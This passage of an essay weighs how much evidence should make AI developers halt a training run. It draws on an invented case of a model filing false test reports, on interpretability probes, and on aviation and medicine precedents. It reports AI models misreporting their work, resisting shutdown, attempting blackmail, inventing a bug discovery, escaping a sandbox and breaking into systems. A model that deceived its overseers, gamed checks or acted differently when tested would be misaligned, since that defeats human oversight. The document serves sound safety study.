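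They could also continue training a copy with a corrected grader. Suppose the false reports have an 80% chance of persisting if the fault is serious and a 10% chance if it was only a bug. If they persist, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability of a serious fault rises from 4.8% to about 29%. If they disappear, the ratio is 2/9, and the probability falls to about 1.1%, which is too low to justify even a two-week halt.

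Testing the model in varied settings would help to distinguish the other explanations. If it makes false reports only where they raise its score, that suggests it is pursuing the score. False reports that gain it nothing suggest imitation or some other aim. The engineers should include tasks that plainly have real consequences, in case the model has been treating its work as an exercise.

Blind review protects against bias in the people involved. The reviewer may want to find deception, and her colleague may want the run to continue. Other staff could classify the transcripts without knowing which version of the run produced them or what anyone hoped to find.

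According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to rerun the models in similar situations after a real incident and search the training data for earlier cases. In a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

All of these checks are weaker if the model can detect that it is being tested. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model's output raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs. When the model had advance instructions to allow the shutdown, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those raised this possibility. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

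Test awareness affects each check differently:

- With clear instructions, the model may obey because it has worked out what the testers want, and behave differently when nobody is testing it.
- With a corrected grader, honest reports may last only as long as the model expects someone to check them.
- Varied settings add little if they all look artificial in the same way.
- Blind review removes the reviewers' bias, but the transcripts may still show behaviour put on for a test.

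Suppose a model with a serious fault has an 80% chance of continuing to make false reports, but only a 30% chance if it can tell it is being tested. If the false reports disappear, the probability of a serious fault is about 3.8% instead of 1.1%, and the two-week halt is still justified.

Summerfield and colleagues also caution that a model that can sort other conversations into tests and real use does not necessarily recognise its own situation. The practical question for a decision about a halt is whether the model behaves differently when tested. The original 14 transcripts have one advantage here, because nobody designed those tasks to test the model's honesty.

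### Whether the motive matters

Some people think the decision to stop should not depend on motives. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents wanted marks or power. They argue that harmful conduct is dangerous whatever its cause, so a developer should stop first and investigate the cause afterwards.

On this view, the cause of the behaviour matters mainly for deciding whether work can resume. Repairing the grader or clarifying the instructions may be enough to restart the run, but if the model has learned a general tendency to deceive people, engineers may have to discard it. If the developer fixes the wrong thing, the hazard will still be there when the run restarts.

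The best objection is that this works only once the conduct is itself harmful. The 14 false reports in the reviewer's case have hurt nobody. The $100 billion loss in the earlier example arises only if the model is learning to deceive people, so without a view about the cause the reviewer has no reason to stop the whole run. The cause also matters in deciding how much work to stop, since a general tendency to deceive, unlike a grader bug, could affect every task and any later model built from this one. thezvi goes further and wants developers to count harmful intent as an incident even when the model gives up the attempt, which would require judging motive before any harm occurred.

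The objection holds for early warnings, where most of the difficult decisions arise. For a break-in or a sabotaged safety control, the conduct alone justifies stopping, though the motive still helps predict what the model might do next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether an agent that wanted a good score would resist being switched off, or even kill a researcher who was about to discover the hack. Nobody has tested how far these agents would have gone.

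The reviewer can act without knowing the cause, since a 4.8% chance of a serious fault is enough to justify stopping the run for two weeks. If the tests haven't identified the cause by then, the company could restart the run only with safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as a separate program that runs every software test the model claims to have run.

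## Interpretability findings as evidence for a halt

A model that can recognise a test might pass every check the reviewer has planned. Interpretability could help, because engineers could look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity while it wrote the 14 false reports.

### Probes, features and interventions

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which successive layers of the model update. A probe is a small program that checks for one pattern in those numbers. To build one, engineers collect examples of honest and dishonest answers, record the model's internal numbers for each, and fit a set of weights. The simplest probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A high total means the numbers resemble those recorded for the dishonest examples.

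A probe for dishonesty shows only a correlation. It may have picked up something that happened to accompany dishonesty in the examples used to train it, such as a subject or a tone. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a probe may also detect information that the model represents but does not use.

A feature is a pattern that seems to represent a concept, such as a particular bridge. An algorithm can find recurring patterns without labelled examples, so features can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Engineers then name each feature after the texts that activate it most, but these names are interpretations and may be wrong.

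In an intervention, engineers alter a pattern in a model's internal activity while it runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it tests whether the pattern affects the behaviour. However, it doesn't prove that the engineers have named the pattern correctly, and removing the pattern may disturb other things the model does.

### How often deception probes are wrong

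Some of the best results for probes come from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Such a lie cannot be detected from the text alone, because the same denial may be true when one model makes it and false when another does.

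One of these models steered business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company. The probes caught 94% of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 47. But the model had also learned to behave normally with users of the free service, and when one of them asked about the goal, the probes caught only 2% of the denials, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in that role, may not represent itself as having the goal. A probe can therefore miss a dangerous tendency that the conversation hasn't brought out.

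Probes were also not clearly better than asking the model whether it had told the truth. Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, where guessing scores 50%. Across eight models with hidden goals, one of the most complex probes had a median score of 90.8%, while a much simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" when asked, had a median of 91.3%.

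A probe with a high score can also catch few of the lies. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks under pressure. In one, an agent ran out of its quota while clearing an email account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted everything. This is close to what the reviewer found. A probe for outright false claims scored 97.9%, but the number of lying runs it caught depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers accepted. The last column below is calculated for a run of 16 turns, the average in the study, assuming that false alarms are independent.

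| False alarms per honest turn | Lying runs caught | Chance of a false alarm in an honest run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 15% |
| 2% | 57% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

On these figures, an alarm at the strictest setting would be only slightly more likely in a lying run than in an honest one. The probe is likely better than this at telling the two apart, because false alarms probably cluster in particular runs. The catch rates also come from only 37 lying runs. Even so, a developer needs to know the error rate for a whole run. The reviewer's run has 200,000 attempts, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt would produce about 2,000 alarms even if nothing were wrong.

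A lie detector's error rate on one kind of lie may not hold for another. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that standard detectors often fail when applied to a different kind of lie, particularly one that the transcript alone does not reveal.

### Reading words the model has not written

Anthropic's study introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words that a model's current internal activity favours most, including words the model never writes. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to write that word, immediately or later, on average across 1,000 texts.

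They tried the lens on a model from a 2025 exercise called an auditing game. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit biases in the programs that score models' answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Because the researchers planted the objective, they know what an audit should find and can use the model to judge auditing methods.

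The lens ranked "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and an older type of lens found neither. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out of a list that also included "ai", "chat" and "bot".

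The researchers also gave 40 ordinary coding requests to the model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared at the start of its answers but hardly ever in a comparison model. They also appeared in an earlier version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. An engineer could treat that as an early warning or as a false alarm, because the words may reflect the documents a model was trained on rather than what it will do.

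Even a clear reading can have several meanings. The study counts "fake" as a sign of deception in the coding requests but as a sign of test awareness in another experiment. In a third case, "fake" appeared when the model read search results that someone else had made up. If the lens showed "fake" while the reviewer's model wrote its false reports, she would still not know whether the model was deceiving someone or treating the task as an exercise.

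### Switching off test awareness

The same study reports an intervention on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, an AI assistant with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers ran six versions of the test 30 times each, then repeated the runs after removing the patterns for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", which suggest that the model has recognised a test.

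| | Unaltered model | Test-awareness patterns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model states in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts at blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the intervention had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts falling in the altered half would be about one in 10,000. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. An evaluation limited to the first 180 runs would have found no attempts.

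The altered model still refused to blackmail in 167 of the 180 runs, generally on ethical grounds, so test awareness explains only part of its good behaviour. The 13 attempts came from a model with part of its activity removed, so they don't show how often the unaltered model would attempt blackmail in real use.

Other models respond differently. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test awareness did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models tried. Strengthening test awareness in one, a version of Llama, reduced its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before these interventions, that model showed signs of test awareness in only 0.8% of its written reasoning, so there may have been little to suppress.

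If the reviewer tested a copy of her model with a corrected grader and the false reports disappeared, she could use this kind of intervention to remove the test-awareness patterns and repeat the test. Honest reports would then be more reassuring, provided she had found the right patterns. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test awareness was detectable inside all six models it studied, although the models expressed only part of it in words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that can help check such readings because it was trained to produce a known marker when it recognises a test without saying so.

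### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues for interpretability as a check on models. People can trick a model into revealing dangerous knowledge in a huge number of ways, and testers discover each one only by trying it. Amodei argues that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all of these tricks systematically and find out what dangerous things it knows. He adds that people avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very harmful, partly because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour.

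A related argument is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could write whatever people wanted to read, but faking its internal activity seems much harder. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks it is right about the flaws in behavioural tests but assumes that interpretability has no equally serious flaws. He first presented the post as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected that description because Amodei had not made so strong a claim.

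Nanda doubts that either approach can be highly reliable against AI far beyond human ability, where "highly reliable" roughly means a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He would still use interpretability alongside other methods, partly because its mistakes may differ from theirs. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

To measure a deception detector's error rate, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say they think such examples are mostly missing. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play, for instance, may be deceiving its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door.

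One of their AI examples is close to the reviewer's case. Other researchers had trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities and penalising it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or training may have given it a habit of harsher wording. Researchers would need to know which to say whether a deception detector should fire.

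Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for statements that the model represents as false, whatever its purpose in making them. Their 2026 results strengthen the case for using probes as alarms. An earlier study had found probes ineffective on seven of the eight models with hidden goals, but theirs worked well on most of them. In tests where agents had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't asked for, their best probe for one model caught at least 25 percentage points more of the unwanted steps than an AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. But a model may report tests it never ran only to earn marks, so a probe could correctly detect the false statement and still leave the reviewer and her colleague disagreeing about the cause.

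### What a probe adds to the 14 transcripts

Suppose the reviewer's company has a probe that fires on 80% of runs with a serious fault and 10% of runs with only a harmless grader bug. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8. If the chance of a serious fault was 1% beforehand, and the probe is the only evidence, the odds after it fires are

(1/99) × 8 = 8/99

which is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. With the invented costs used earlier, six months is a better choice than two weeks above 6%, so the probe alone would just justify the longer halt. But if it fired on 13% of harmless runs instead of 10%, the probability would be 5.9% and the answer would change.

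The transcripts had a likelihood ratio of 5. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply to 40, and the probability of a serious fault is 40/139, or about 29%. That would be more than enough to justify a six-month halt.

The probe and the transcripts may not be independent evidence, because a probe trained on false statements would probably respond to the 14 false reports whatever had caused them. If so, treating the probe as independent would mostly count the transcripts twice. Suppose it fires on 70% of harmless runs that contain transcripts like hers. Its likelihood ratio in her case is then only 80/70, and the probability rises from 4.8% to about 5.5%, which does not justify a six-month halt.

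The design of a probe can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts of the agents they tested to a second model and probed that model's internal activity instead of the agents' own, so their probe could find only what was already in the text.

The reviewer would learn more by using the probe on tasks where her model made no false reports, as the lens study did with ordinary coding requests. She could also train a small copy with a deliberately faulty grader and see how often the probe fires on it, though she couldn't be certain the copy was harmless. The probe doesn't have to add much, since a ratio above about 1.3 among runs with transcripts like hers would raise the combined probability above 6%.

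### Starting a halt, supporting it and going on

A probe can be useful for starting a short halt even if it often gives false alarms. A developer that checked 50 harmless runs once each with the reviewer's probe could expect about five false alarms. At the earlier figure of $600,000 for an hour's halt, halting for an hour after each would cost about $3 million. The probe must catch most real hazards, and staff need to know roughly how many false alarms to expect so that they don't ignore the alarms. OpenAI uses detectors of internal activity as a first alarm that passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators.

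An interpretability reading can support a longer halt only if it has a low false-alarm rate on harmless cases that look like the dangerous one and is somewhat independent of the other evidence. Intervening on the pattern it detects is especially useful, since this can show whether the pattern affects the behaviour people are worried about.

A probe must be most reliable when a developer continues because it found nothing, since the developer has to know how often it misses hazards, including kinds it was not trained on. Suppose there is an even chance that the fault in the reviewer's run is of a kind the probe cannot detect, in which case the probe fires no more often than on harmless runs. The next table gives the probability of a serious fault given both the transcripts and the probe result, assuming the two are independent.

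| Result | The probe can detect this kind of fault | Even chance that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The probe fires | 29% | 19% |
| The probe does not fire | 1.1% | 3.0% |

If the probe fires, doubt about what it can detect makes little difference, because both figures in the top row justify a long halt. If it does not fire, that doubt determines whether a two-week halt is justified, because 1.1% is below the 2% threshold and 3.0% is above it. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer can show that the probe would have detected the fault.

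It is hard to show that a model has no serious hidden problems. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* asks how an audit can rule out serious problems it didn't find, and a passage quoted in the discussion of Nanda's post includes the question, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" One commenter there replied that if engineers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers try to explain. Anthropic's researchers do not claim that monitoring with their lens is enough. The lens might show no trace of a well-practised behaviour, and it may miss a plan that has no single-word name.

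Repeated use of a probe can make a clean result even weaker evidence that a run is sound. A developer that discards every run the probe flags will tend to keep the faulty runs that the probe cannot detect.

### What developers have acted on

No company cited an interpretability finding as its reason for any of the seven halts disclosed in 2026. OpenAI, for example, based its restrictions on Astra on tests of what the model could do. One of its internal detectors may have raised the first alarm in the September sandbox escape, but OpenAI justified that halt by what the agent had done and did not cite a clean internal reading when it resumed training.

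The lens study includes episodes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything suggesting deception. These readings helped the researchers understand what was happening, but they could have established the misconduct from the transcript alone.

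Developers may also prefer behavioural evidence because it is easier to explain. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that anyone could persuade others that a model is deceptive without such evidence. The reviewer would have the same difficulty persuading her colleague, who can read a false report himself but would have to trust a probe's error rate.

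## How aviation, spaceflight and medicine stopped under doubt

Decision-makers in other fields have had to choose whether to stop work when the evidence of a hazard was thin, and in some cases people later learned whether the hazard was real. Those cases make it possible to check what would have happened under different evidence standards.

### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections to keep burning gas inside. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, and the engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly.

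The Thiokol engineers' main evidence came from a flight a year earlier, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. That flight's O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any launch, and hot gas had leaked past some of them and left black soot. Thiokol so recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone on the conference call pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. When the engineer Roger Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber springs back.

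George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that it might delay the shuttle until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

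The burden of proof was reversed during the call. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that they were not. Lund testified, "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and he noticed the reversal only days after the call. An engineer who took part told The Public's Radio 40 years later that nobody could have met such a burden. Five of the seals held on the day of the accident, as the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out, so even a proof that the cold would make every seal fail would have been wrong.

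NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. That was a reasonable reading of what they saw that night, because the managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission found a pattern when it included the undamaged flights.

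| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission chose the temperature cutoff after seeing the results. But anyone with the flight records could have made the same count before the launch. Neither NASA nor Thiokol did, which is partly why the engineers failed a test of objective evidence.

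At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait until noon or the afternoon. By nine they wanted a minimum temperature, which could have stopped launches for months, and Mulloy was objecting to this when he complained about April. NASA could have granted the first request and argued about the second later. The afternoon might still have been too cold, but the engineers would have had time to plot all 24 flights. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a day's delay, a 0.1% chance that waiting would prevent the loss was enough to justify waiting.

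The launch director and three other senior officials never heard that Thiokol had objected. The director said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

### What the popular version gets wrong

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) concluded that the Challenger accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". In *Theorizing disaster*, she describes how she began with the best-known explanation, that managers under schedule pressure broke NASA's rules and gambled with the crew's lives, and abandoned it after studying NASA's records.

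Mulloy placed a formal "launch constraint" on the boosters in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. Members of the Commission thought he had ignored a safety rule. But Vaughan found that a constraint at NASA guaranteed an extra review before each launch, and that a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place.

Expert opinion was also more divided than it appeared at the hearings. Fifteen working engineers took part in the conference call, but only the seven who opposed the launch testified. Boisjoly told the Commission that no engineer in Thiokol's room had spoken in favour of launching. Both accounts may be right, since engineers who favoured the launch may have kept quiet or been at one of the other two locations.

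Vaughan's version is in some ways more troubling than the popular one, because honest people following procedure produced the same result. NASA had not expected any O-ring damage. When some appeared, engineers and managers analysed it together and judged it acceptable, and each safe return became a reason to accept a little more. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In 1985 a ring in one joint lost 0.171 inches to hot gas, more than twice the maximum the latest model predicted. NASA changed a leak test and kept flying. An AI developer could drift in the same way if every run with a few false reports ended harmlessly and made the next few false reports look normal. Limits set in advance offer little protection if the people who apply them can loosen them after each breach.

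Boisjoly told Vaughan that she made the engineers sound like puppets. His own objections that night show that individuals could still speak up, though by then the people he had to persuade could cite years of successful flights.

### Three days in March 2019

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The similarities were obvious within days. *Two Boeing 737 Max 8 Flights End in Tragedy* (Levin and Johnsson, 2019) noted that each plane was almost new, flew erratically soon after take-off, and crashed after its pilots had asked to return to the airport.

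| Regulator | Date of grounding | Days after the second crash | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March | 1 | Both planes were new and crashed during take-off |
| European Union | 12 March | 2 | A shared cause could not be excluded |
| Canada | 13 March | 3 | Satellite data showed possible but unproven similarities |
| United States | 13 March | 3 | Wreckage and satellite data suggested a possible shared cause |

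When China's regulator grounded the 737 MAX 8, it cited a principle of zero tolerance for safety hazards and "some degree of similarity" between the crashes, according to DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019). Industry insiders told Zhou and Lu, of the South China Morning Post, that the speed of the grounding reflected a deeply cautious culture. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, but its regulator said that only safety had mattered.

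The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained until 13 March that it had no data showing the Boeing 737 Max to be unsafe, as WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reports. By then at least 42 other countries had grounded the plane, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. The FAA's emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites only "some similarities" that warranted investigating whether the crashes had a shared cause. The FAA acted without proof, but it waited for physical evidence connecting the crashes, while China acted on the circumstances alone.

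The two 737 MAX crashes were themselves data. Suppose the aircraft had made half a million flights, and that a sound modern airliner has one fatal crash in five million flights. The expected number of crashes would then be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be about one in 200. The true odds are less striking, because people would have noticed a similar cluster in any type of aircraft, but "no data" was still a poor description of what the FAA had.

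Investigators later connected both crashes to flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The FAA kept the planes on the ground for 20 months. It had required stronger evidence than China did, which delayed a correct halt by two days, and no third plane crashed during the delay.

The deadly delay came earlier, in the 132 days between the crashes, when regulators everywhere let the plane fly. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was working on a fix, and the FAA judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until it was ready. China's rule would not have helped then, because there was no second crash to compare with the first. A rule that grounded any new aircraft after its first fatal crash until someone had explained the cause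 would have helped, but it would also ground many sound aircraft after accidents caused by weather or poor maintenance.

### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

On 13 April 2021 two US health agencies, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed blood clots in the brain along with low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot, and one had died. About 6.8 million people had received the vaccine, so the known rate was less than one in a million.

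The agencies acted on so few cases because that combination is extremely unusual. European regulators had also just linked a similar disorder to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in much the same way. And doctors needed a warning whether or not the vaccine stayed in use, because heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this disorder worse.

During the ten-day pause, officials looked for more cases, bringing the total to 15. All were in women, most of them under 50. The rate in women aged 18 to 49 was about seven per million doses, much higher than the first figure. The agencies' advisers estimated that a million doses in that group would still prevent about 300 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April and added a warning.

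In this case the hazard was real, but resuming was still reasonable. Confirming a hazard therefore does not settle how long a halt should last. The agencies' advice changed once other vaccines were plentiful. They recommended those over Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to people who could not or would not take another.

The pause probably damaged trust in this vaccine. When the health research organisation KFF polled Americans later that April, fewer than half were confident that it was safe, compared with about seven in ten for each of the two main alternatives. The effect on vaccination as a whole is much harder to measure. Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked at about the time of the pause and then fell, but by then many of the people who most wanted a vaccine had already had one.

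### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with similar patients who don't. Before it starts, researchers usually decide when they will look at the results and what would make them stop early. An independent committee sees the results as they arrive. The company and the doctors usually don't, so the people who most want the trial to continue don't judge whether it should.

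Researchers fix the rule for stopping a drug trial in advance because checking the results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers use a test that has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect if they apply it once, at the end. If they instead apply it to all the data so far at five evenly spaced points, and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%.

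Statisticians correct for repeated looks at the data by requiring stronger evidence at each look. One common design with five looks requires, at every look, a result that chance alone would produce about 1.6% of the time. Another sets the threshold at about one in 200,000 for the first look and relaxes it to about 4% by the last. Both keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%.

Many trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. In a hypothetical trial with two equal groups, 12 patients on the drug have died, compared with 3 in the other group. If the drug had no effect, a result at least this bad for the drug would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time. A committee with a 2.5% limit for harm would stop the trial. If the numbers were reversed, so that the drug seemed to save lives, a committee with a 0.1% limit for benefit would let the trial continue.

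Stopping a trial for harm takes less evidence than stopping it for benefit. Evidence of benefit has to be strong enough to convince doctors to treat many thousands of people, and trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate it. Evidence of harm can be weaker because patients should not have to keep dying to establish exactly how harmful a drug is. As a result, bad luck will sometimes end the trial of a good drug. Committees can also use their judgement and treat the limits as guides. Separately, the FDA can halt a trial by imposing a clinical hold.

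The developer in the invented AI case could use the same arithmetic. Suppose it tests each day's transcripts separately for an unusual number of false reports, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a three-week run, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66%. Reducing that to 5% would mean cutting the daily chance to about 0.24%, and the tests would then miss more real problems. As with halts that any of 20 employees can call, the 5% daily limit is workable only if each halt is very short.

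### What AI lacks

All these decisions depended on events that people could count, such as crashes per flight or clots per dose. The reviewer can count false reports, but the harm she fears has never happened, and nobody knows how many false reports would come before it.

The mechanisms were also easier to investigate. Engineers can cool a piece of rubber and time how quickly it springs back, but there is no comparable test yet for whether an AI's habit of false reporting will grow into a general tendency to deceive. And everyone agreed on what counted as failure, such as an aircraft crash, whereas AI developers have left phrases such as "meaningful uplift" undefined.

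Aviation and medicine also had regulators that could stop the work and had no product to sell. Aviation had dozens of them, so China's regulator could act without waiting for the FAA. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to stop, and outside evaluators such as METR can only advise them.

Challenger is the closest parallel in this respect. NASA largely judged its own safety, and Vaughan reports that outside safety regulators inspected it infrequently and relied on its engineers to tell them what was serious. The shuttle had flown only 24 times, and the question was how it would behave in colder conditions than on any earlier flight. A developer training a more capable model than any before it has the same difficulty. But the developer has one advantage over NASA, because it can save a copy of the model, stop, and run the doubtful part again.

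### The stops nobody remembers

The three decisions allow a rough test of the four views on how much evidence should be enough to stop. The entries below are judgements about how each standard would probably have worked.

| Standard | Challenger | 737 MAX | Johnson & Johnson vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief in danger | Delay | Ground after the second crash | Pause |
| Objective evidence of danger | Launch on the data shown that night; delay on the full record | Ground after the second crash, up to three days later | Pause |
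| Safety shown first | Delay, since NASA's coldest test of a whole joint was at 40°F | Ground after the first crash | Pause, perhaps for much longer than ten days |
| Short stop on weak evidence | Delay for some hours | Ground after the second crash | Pause for days |

Only requiring objective evidence leads to a clearly wrong decision, and only when people apply that standard to incomplete facts in a single evening. But the hazard was real in all three cases, so a rule to stop at every complaint would have been right each time.

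People remember such cases because of the deaths, while needless stops leave little trace. According to Vaughan, NASA had already delayed Challenger's launch three times and the previous shuttle's launch seven times, and the booster engineers who opposed launching Challenger had once caused a two-month delay. Few people have heard of these delays, and nobody can say which of them, if any, prevented an accident.

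Suppose engineers give 1,000 warnings and 10 of them are right. If managers ignore them all, there will be 10 disasters, and each inquiry will find that an engineer had warned of the danger. Anyone who reads only the inquiries will conclude that worried engineers are always right, although 99% of the warnings were wrong. If managers act on them all, there will be 1,000 delays and no disasters, and the engineers will look like alarmists.
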